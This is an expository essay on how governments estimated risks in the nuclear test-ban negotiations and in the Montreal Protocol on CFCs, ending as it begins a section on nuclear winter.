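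France and China did not sign the treaty. France, which first tested in 1960, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which first tested in 1964, did so until 1980. Together they added 31 megatons, about 7 per cent of the final total. By 1973 other states could use opposition to fallout against them. In May of that year Australia began proceedings against France at the International Court of Justice and filed a *Request for the indication of Interim Measures of Protection* (1973). Higuchi credits the idea of fallout as an unacceptable hazard with creating the international pressure on both countries to stop, and notes that no country that has declared itself a nuclear power since then has tested a weapon in the air.

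## Estimating the risk of cheating on a nuclear test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground tests largely because the United States doubted that it could detect violations of a ban on them. Before giving up a weapon, a government has to estimate the chance that a rival will cheat unseen, and how much the rival would gain. Estimates of deaths from fallout gave governments a reason to stop testing, but between 1958 and 1963 the Americans also had estimates of the risk of undetected cheating, which weighed against banning all tests.

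A monitoring network can miss a secret test or detect an earthquake that nobody can distinguish from a test. The second problem caused most of the trouble. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves as strong as those from a 1.7-kiloton bomb (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Detecting a signal is easier than identifying its source. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the American monitoring network of the time was 90 to 100 per cent certain to detect a 10-kiloton underground explosion but could not identify it as nuclear.

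The fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Seismologists locate the source of the waves by comparing their arrival times at several stations. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first P-wave should move the ground upward at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. In 1958 this "first motion" was the only test the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. It proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

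A better method compares P-waves with surface waves, which travel along the ground. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes data from Nevada in which earthquakes produced surface waves more than six times larger, on average, than those from explosions with P-waves of the same size. Seismologists published important early evidence of this difference in June 1963, too late to affect the negotiations.

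To estimate an explosion's yield, seismologists first calculate a magnitude from the size of its seismic waves. Magnitude is logarithmic, so each additional unit means waves ten times larger. They then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula of the form m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are estimated from explosions of known yield. The resulting yield estimate depends heavily on where those explosions took place.

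| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American formula for Nevada, about 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, revised 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

### The Geneva experts

Early in 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe studied whether the United States could monitor a test ban. It reported in April that 24 stations inside the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel had seismic records from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada called Rainier. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested.

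Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 for what became known as the Conference of Experts. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to a kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the British delegation's leader, suggested a compromise. The conference's final report recommended 170 to 180 posts, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

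The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their estimate that the remainder would include 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. The Soviet estimate was 20 and the American estimate was 100. The Western delegations wanted to inspect every one of these events, while the Soviet delegation wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

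### Two explosions change the figures

The estimate lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as expected might resemble an explosion of a given size. The proposed network would therefore identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than above 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

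American seismologists had concluded that explosions produced weaker signals than they had thought, and they reduced Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so even a slight reduction adds many events that might be bombs. The seismologists also decided that they could rely on the first motion only if it was three times as large as the background noise, rather than twice.

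This conclusion rested on very little evidence. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the series gave usable data, and the stated error on Rainier's magnitude was plus or minus 0.4, twice the size of the correction. The Soviet scientists made a weak objection that the Americans had used the wrong seismometers. Their better objection was that the Americans had averaged in readings from distances where the Earth's structure makes P-waves faint.

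Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, then calculated that an explosion inside a large underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, presented the theory in Geneva alongside Latter. He later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, since the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Small experiments with chemical explosives supported the principle but suggested a smaller effect than Latter had calculated. An American project to test the principle with nuclear explosions had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting work on the cavity.

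Romney's estimate was much too high. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes they could not distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion was about zero a year. He had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated what the network could detect and how large a signal a given yield would produce. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network would have worked down to about magnitude 3, whereas officials at the time said they wanted a capability of about magnitude 4.

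The Berkner panel recommended much larger groups of instruments at each control post and, according to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. It also asked for seismology funding to rise from about $0.7 million to about $18 million a year, and the government paid. This funding, along with the underground tests that a comprehensive ban would have prevented, produced much of the knowledge that later corrected Romney's estimate.

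### How many inspections a year

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground explosions only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. It also wanted to inspect 30 per cent of unidentified events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold in March, on condition that both sides also stop smaller tests for the time being, but it offered no inspection quota. The two sides then bargained over the quota, which Richards and Zavales trace through the following offers.

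| Date | Western offer for yearly inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | about 20 | no quota |
| 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12 to 20 | none, because inspectors could spy |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | none, with automatic stations instead |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The two sides also disagreed about how many automatic stations the Soviet Union should host. These were sealed recorders that no foreigner would have to operate. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviet negotiators would accept only three.

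An inspection quota can deter cheating without covering every suspicious event. If inspectors choose 30 per cent of the events at random, a single secret test has a 70 per cent chance of escaping inspection, but a series of five has only a 17 per cent chance of escaping entirely. This assumes that inspectors go to the right place and recognise what they find. The Gnome test in New Mexico in December 1961 cast doubt on that assumption. The explosion was 350 metres underground, but standard methods put it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, so it would have been classified as an earthquake.

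The estimated number of suspicious events also fell during the negotiations. In March 1962 American and British experts thought that Western stations outside the Soviet Union could detect about 125 shallow events there a year, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). By July American officials had better earthquake records. They put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at about 40 and expected only 10 to 15 events a year above that magnitude to remain unidentified. The three inspections offered by the Soviet Union would have covered 20 to 30 per cent of these, close to the share that the United States had considered sufficient in 1960, so the offer was more reasonable than it looked. But the Americans had by then dropped the magnitude threshold, so they also had to worry about smaller, more numerous events.

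Even an agreed number might not have produced a treaty. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a comprehensive ban, and Edward Teller told Republican congressmen in January 1963 that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Opponents could cite the detection estimates as a respectable argument, but people like Teller would have opposed a ban without them.

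### Kennedy's comparison

In his television address of July 1963, Kennedy conceded that "secret violations are possible". He called the treaty's risks small and said that "the far greater risks to our security are the risks of unrestricted testing". He listed an arms race, new nuclear powers, pollution and nuclear war among these.

Two weeks later, Kennedy (1963) explained his reasoning in more detail in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He argued that a government could not be sure of hiding an illegal test and had little reason to try while it could legally test underground. He added that even if some illegal tests escaped detection, they could not give another country enough of an advantage to stop American forces from surviving an attack and retaliating.

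This was a comparative risk assessment without numbers. Kennedy did not need to know the chance of missing a violation if the consequences were small. Teller disagreed about those consequences and told senators that ratifying the treaty would increase the chances of war. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19 in September, after Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff an extensive programme of underground tests.

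The comparison was easier to make for this treaty than it would have been for a comprehensive ban. If all tests were illegal, a secret underground test would be worth more to a country that cheated, and harder to detect. In 1962, a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze had concluded that tests too small to detect would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapons design.

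### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at that number. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. His Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, then raised this to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. According to Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the American military had wanted 600 kilotons. Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, heard this from a former deputy of Kissinger's ten years after the signing. Kissinger agreed on 200 with the Soviet Foreign Minister, Andrei Gromyko, but later had Nixon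 propose 150. When Gromyko held out for 200, the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen.

Stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, and in both accounts the choice depended on considerations other than verification. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 kilotons mainly because it interfered little with their weapons programme. That limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on an Arctic island. The limit did not take effect until 1976, and the United States used the delay to test new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield.

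### A geological error and charges of cheating

Seismologists could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but they could measure its yield only roughly. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does. The Americans had known since the mid-1960s that their Nevada formula for estimating yield needed a correction for such differences. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

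Under the published formulas in the first table, a legal test of 150 kilotons at the Soviet site would register about magnitude 6.1, which the 1981 Nevada formula converts to roughly 470 kilotons, about three times the actual yield.

In 1976 the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration later protested privately. The Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. With that correction, the legal test in the example would still appear to be about 265 kilotons. The choice made sense for analysts whose priority was to catch every violation, but it made false accusations likely. From 1981 the U.S. government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's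 *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and concluded that verification had to be "ironclad" before the United States signed anything.

The estimates also had random error. Officials said they were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, but a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of giving a reading of 150 or less, and the same chance of giving a reading of 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not count on low readings, especially over a series of tests. Analysts could also reduce the random error by measuring different kinds of waves. Two independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.6.

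Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on the failure to allow properly for geology. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce. *Lies that stopped a test ban* goes further and claims that the accusations "were known to be false when first made". That is hard to prove, but some officials clearly found the doubts convenient. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a comprehensive ban welcomed time spent on monitoring methods that would be useless for enforcing one. (Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site, so he was not a neutral observer either.)

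The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data, including the yields of past tests, which would have corrected the geological error. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators were unwilling to ratify while they doubted the yield estimates. The exchange took place in June 1988. That summer each government let the other measure one of its tests at the test site. The Americans favoured a method that recorded how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a nearby hole. The *Washington Post* reported that this gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the American test, apparently above the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140. The cable readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error of 30 per cent, so they did not show that the United States had cheated, and the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests.

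In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded four of the recent ones, and its readings matched the published yields to within 30 per cent. In 1990 the American government stopped calling violations "likely", although it still said past evidence suggested some had occurred. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint measurements with making ratification possible.

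### The comprehensive treaty

The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. Its network has 170 seismic stations, as many as in the design that negotiators discussed in 1960. The 50 main stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Alnilin's *من سيكسر الصمت النووي؟* ("Who will break the nuclear silence?") attributes the rejection to doubts about verification and concern that the American arsenal might become unreliable without tests. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match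 the American position, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time"). Even though the treaty is not in force, fewer than a dozen of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades.

That restraint now looks less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume testing to keep level with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both denied it. In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of one alleged test (Landay, 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). He said that on 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site, 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and said China had muffled it. The organisation that runs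 the monitoring network replied that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes at which its system can detect explosions, so it could not tell what had caused them. A Chinese spokesman called the charge an attempt "to fabricate excuses for resuming" American tests (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*).

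The detection level of 500 tonnes is about a fortieth of the 20 kilotons that worried Wadsworth in 1959, but the dispute is similar. No network can identify every small event, and a government that expects cheating can suspect that an unidentified one was a bomb. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The comprehensive treaty provides for on-site inspections, which might settle a case like Lop Nor, but no government can demand one until the treaty is in force.

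## Ozone loss, skin cancer estimates and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam, solvents and spray cans. Atmospheric chemists suspected them of destroying ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists could measure radioactive fallout in milk and teeth, but in 1987 nobody had firmly established any loss of ozone over the places where most people live.

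### From spray cans to skin cancer

CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them seem ideal. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability also made them dangerous. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, explained their reasoning to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Most gases break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so each atom can break up thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs last for roughly 75 to 100 years, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

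To estimate how many deaths emissions will cause, an analyst has to estimate the percentage of ozone lost, the extra ultraviolet light at the ground, the extra cancers and the share of those that are fatal. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the rule of thumb that ultraviolet light increases by about twice the percentage of ozone lost, so a 5 per cent loss means about 10 per cent more ultraviolet. A 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1 per cent of ozone lost.

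Officials summarised the evidence on skin cancer deaths in briefing papers for a White House meeting in May 1987 (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). Each year, over 400,000 Americans developed the common skin cancers and about 4,000 died of them, while 25,000 developed melanoma and 5,000 died of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would raise melanoma deaths by 0.8 to 1.5 per cent, so a lasting 5 per cent loss would kill an extra 200 to 375 Americans a year. The officials noted that the link between ozone loss and melanoma was uncertain, because some studies had found no relationship between melanoma and latitude, and outdoor workers got it less often than indoor workers.

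### The forecasts rise and fall

The estimate of ozone loss was the least stable part of the chain, because the answer changed each time scientists refined their models.

| Year | Forecast by | Ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina | 7–13% over a century |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% eventually |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% eventually |
| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5–9% eventually |
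| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% eventually |

The 1974 range comes from Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account. It adds that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the next two figures, and a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) gives the last two. Jacobs also mentions a British government report that described all such estimates as of doubtful significance. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), some US delegates said in 1982 that they would not have imposed the ban if they had known what they now knew.

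Yet formal negotiations on controls opened in December 1986, when the Academy's latest forecast was its lowest. One reason was that the Academy had assumed constant use of CFCs, and use might grow. If production grew by 3 per cent a year, one of the rates in the White House papers, it would be fourteen times as large after ninety years. A large international review in 1986 concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. American officials had also begun to cite a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly rather than decline in proportion to emissions. Because CFCs last for a century, a government that waited for proof could not quickly undo the damage.

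The Clean Air Act also required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, a much lower standard than proof. After an environmental group sued, a court ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision by 1 December 1987. If there was no treaty by then, American companies might face controls that their foreign competitors did not, so even officials who doubted the models had a reason to want an international agreement. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) also traces the EPA's action plan to a lawyer's petition made long before the science was certain.

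Accounts differ on how the Antarctic ozone hole influenced the negotiations. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Satellites had missed this because their computers automatically discarded readings so far below model predictions. Sunstein quotes the view that the discovery "dramatically transformed" the politics of the negotiations. Benedick, however, recalled that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes, and the White House papers described it as consistent with the theory about CFCs but not proof of it. Both accounts could be right, because the hole alarmed the public but negotiators could not yet use it as evidence of what CFCs would do elsewhere.

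### A million American deaths

In November 1986 the EPA issued a preliminary estimate that CFC emissions, if they kept growing at recent rates, could cause 40 million extra skin cancers and 800,000 deaths in the United States by 2075 (Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*). The same month, the State Department said the United States would seek to negotiate a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent.

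Early in 1987 Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, and his allies in the budget office and several other departments tried to reverse this position. They questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) documents the dispute. The President's Council of Economic Advisers was also sceptical of regulation at first. In May it circulated its own comparison of costs and benefits, which one of its members, Moore (1987), wrote up in *Ozone Background Paper*.

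| | Freeze and 20% cut | Further 30% cut |
|---|---|---|
| American skin cancer deaths avoided | 992,900 | 78,700 |
| Value of avoiding them, in 1987 dollars | $1,328 billion | $106 billion |

The figures covered everyone then alive and everyone born by 2075. The economists discounted deaths in the distant future, and their dollar estimate works out to about $1.3 million per death. They estimated that the freeze and the first cut would cost at most $13 billion, so the benefits were about a hundred times the costs.

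A figure like 992,900 was far more precise than the evidence allowed. The briefing papers for the same meeting reported that measured ozone above 35 kilometres was up to 50 per cent higher than the models indicated. They also reported that ground stations showed no trend, while satellites showed a decline that might be real or might come from a drifting sensor. But the estimated benefits were a hundred times the costs, so they would still be twice the costs if the true number of deaths were fifty times smaller.

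Critics also objected that the calculation assumed people would not protect themselves. Benedick recalls opponents suggesting that cowboy hats and sunglasses would solve the problem. The economists answered, reasonably, that people value going outdoors without covering up, so having to cover up would itself be a harm from ozone loss. Their calculation also left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and damage to crops and fisheries.

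The calculation was less decisive on whether to cut by 20 or 50 per cent, which the cabinet was debating. A freeze with a 20 per cent cut would prevent 93 per cent of the deaths that a 50 per cent cut would prevent, since most of the projected harm came from growth in CFC use. The State Department and the EPA argued that a 20 per cent treaty would give a false impression that governments had done enough. Moore thought the further cut was also justified, though its ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller. Even if it had cost another $13 billion, its benefits would have been about eight times that amount.

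Reagan met his cabinet on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Why he did so is unclear. Benedick called the economists' study a "major break" in the dispute, but he credited the decision mainly to private interventions by George Shultz, the Secretary of State. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) gives economic arguments a significant role. Lee Thomas, who headed the EPA, told TIME that Reagan became especially supportive once it was clear that business backed controls and that alternatives had a market. The American position was six months older than the economists' estimate, so the estimate cannot have produced it, but it probably made the position much harder to reverse.

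### Whether the United States would have gained alone

The EPA's final assessment, the *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), compared eight sets of controls, including one in which only the United States acted. Sunstein uses the agency's figures to argue that the United States had good reason to adopt the Protocol's requirements even if no other country joined.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
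|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States (1985 dollars) | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |

If the United States had acted alone, it would only have delayed ozone loss, because by 2100 other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the country had done nothing. This supports the statement in the White House papers that American action alone would not protect the ozone layer. But the delay would have saved many lives, and the estimated benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost. If other countries joined, the United States would gain another $2.2 trillion at no extra cost. A government in this position has little reason to cheat on an agreement.

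The estimated benefits depend heavily on how far ahead the analyst looks. The EPA expected over five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut. Sunstein also reports estimates based on a Canadian study, which covered the whole world but only to 2060, and found 333,500 deaths avoided. These estimates put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of about five to one. The treaty was still a good bargain, but most of the estimated American benefit lay in decades when the models predicted that much of the ozone would be gone.

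*EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, accused the EPA of grossly overstating the danger. It pointed out that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. This was a reasonable complaint about the evidence, and Benedick conceded that the few measurements available in 1987 showed a decrease. It is a weaker argument against the treaty, which was meant to prevent ozone losses that the models projected mostly for the twenty-first century.

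The United States led on ozone but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Sunstein explains the difference by pointing to prominent analyses of Kyoto, which showed the United States paying far more than it gained, perhaps even if every party complied. European governments also reversed their positions, resisting controls on CFCs but later supporting controls on greenhouse gases. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than causes ozone loss. This is a fair warning about the numbers, but Sunstein claims only that officials believed them, and he seems to be right about that in the case of the United States.

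### Agreement without agreed numbers

Sunstein's explanation works less well for the countries that had to be persuaded. European governments had access to the same science but did not accept that it justified cuts. Benedick writes that the European Community's position relied heavily on data from a few chemical companies, and that his team once found an official instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

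The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that shared knowledge produced the treaty. According to India Environment Portal's description of her book in *Science backs the politically correct*, she believes the critical factor was the power of competing bodies of knowledge, and that framing and interpretation determined what the science meant for policy. The dispute over the second cut fits her argument. The draft treaty of April 1987 offered two versions of the further 30 per cent cut, one taking effect after six years if a majority of parties voted for it, the other after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it. Faced with the same uncertain assessment, governments would keep the old limit under the first rule and adopt the new one under the second. Reagan chose the automatic cut, so its opponents would have to persuade other parties to vote against it.

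Benedick gives more weight to scientific assessments and to industry. He thinks international panels gave governments a common body of evidence, even though the forecasts remained uncertain. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had once told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". But in September 1986, three months before the formal talks, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls. Edward Parson, whose history of the negotiations Sunstein cites, connects the shift to progress on substitutes. DuPont expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, but CFCs were only a small part of the price of most products that used them. As underground testing had done in 1963, substitutes were reducing the benefit that people would have to give up.

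The negotiators settled on a 50 per cent cut as a compromise between the Americans, who had proposed 95 per cent, and the Europeans, who had proposed a freeze. Models suggested that this would keep ozone loss small, which made it defensible, but the results did not point to that figure in particular. Parson thinks that the most important factor was a group of American officials who took an extreme position and held it through months of opposition. For halons, related chemicals that are useful for fighting fires, governments agreed only to freeze production, partly because their armed forces wanted them.

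Estimates of skin cancer carried little weight in poorer countries. The disease mainly threatens people with light skin, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had caused over 90 per cent of the problem. The Protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use of the controlled chemicals for ten years before making cuts, and a fund that began with $400 million helped them pay for alternatives. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. By April 1987 the negotiators had agreed to ban bulk imports of CFCs from these countries, so that producers could not avoid the limits by moving their factories there and exporting to members.

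### From a half to zero

The Protocol required scientists to reassess the evidence regularly so that governments could change the limits. In September 1987, while the negotiators were still in Montreal, researchers were already sampling the Antarctic atmosphere with balloons and a converted spy plane. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that NASA had established, reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 1989) put the loss at 3 to 5 per cent over part of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1988. The models behind the treaty had predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels.

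The Antarctic results also revealed something like a danger point. Chlorine there had no visible effect on ozone as it rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion, but once it passed about 2 parts per billion, the springtime collapse began. By 1988 the level was 3 and rising. Benedick explained that stabilising it would make the hole permanent, so governments had to bring it back down to 2. A 50 per cent cut could not do this, because the remaining emissions would keep adding to gases that last for a century. In April 1989 American campaigners cited new EPA findings that the existing limits would allow the problem to worsen drastically (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989)).

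By then fifteen CFC producers were jointly sponsoring research on the safety of alternatives, and the first assessment under the Protocol drew on it, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer whose interests had helped to keep Britain opposed to controls, now saw a market for substitutes. In London in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. The 1987 treaty had made this easier by giving companies reason to expect that research into alternatives would be profitable. AT&T, for example, announced a solvent derived from citrus fruit that could replace the CFC used to clean circuit boards.

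Estimates of the harm kept rising after countries agreed to the phase-out. In 1991 the head of the EPA announced that ozone over the United States had declined by 4 to 5 per cent, not the 1 to 3 per cent estimated earlier, and that this could mean 200,000 more skin cancer deaths over fifty years (Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*). The parties have since extended the Protocol from 8 chemicals to more than 90. The EPA now estimates that the Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, a figure that depends on a model of what would have happened without it. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the National Security Archive cites an estimate that phasing them out will avoid 0.5 to 1 degree Celsius of warming by 2100, a benefit that the economists of 1987 did not count.

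An international assessment in October 2022 found that the ozone layer was on track to recover within decades. NASA projected in 2006 that the ozone layer over Antarctica would not fully recover until about 2068, some eighty years after the treaty, because the CFCs already in the atmosphere break down slowly.

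## Nuclear winter and the argument for smaller arsenals

While governments were arguing about CFCs, another group of atmospheric scientists calculated what a nuclear war would do to the climate. They concluded that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war. The astronomer Carl Sagan, the best known of them, argued from this estimate of consequences alone that the superpowers should cut their arsenals by more than 90 per cent.

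### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings over a wide area. Burning cities give off black smoke, and the soot in it absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but a firestorm can carry it higher. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, so it keeps rising. The stratosphere has no rain to remove the soot, so it spreads around the world and can stay aloft for years. The ground below gets less light and cools, and crops fail.

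A small drop in temperature can do serious damage. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) gave the example of Indonesia's Tambora volcano, whose 1815 eruption cooled the world by only about 1°C. Hard freezes followed, and 1816 became known in Europe and America as the year without a summer. He reported that a cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize growing in the United States. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere caused no such cooling because governments spread them over many years and held them above deserts, coral atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

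The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of that fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

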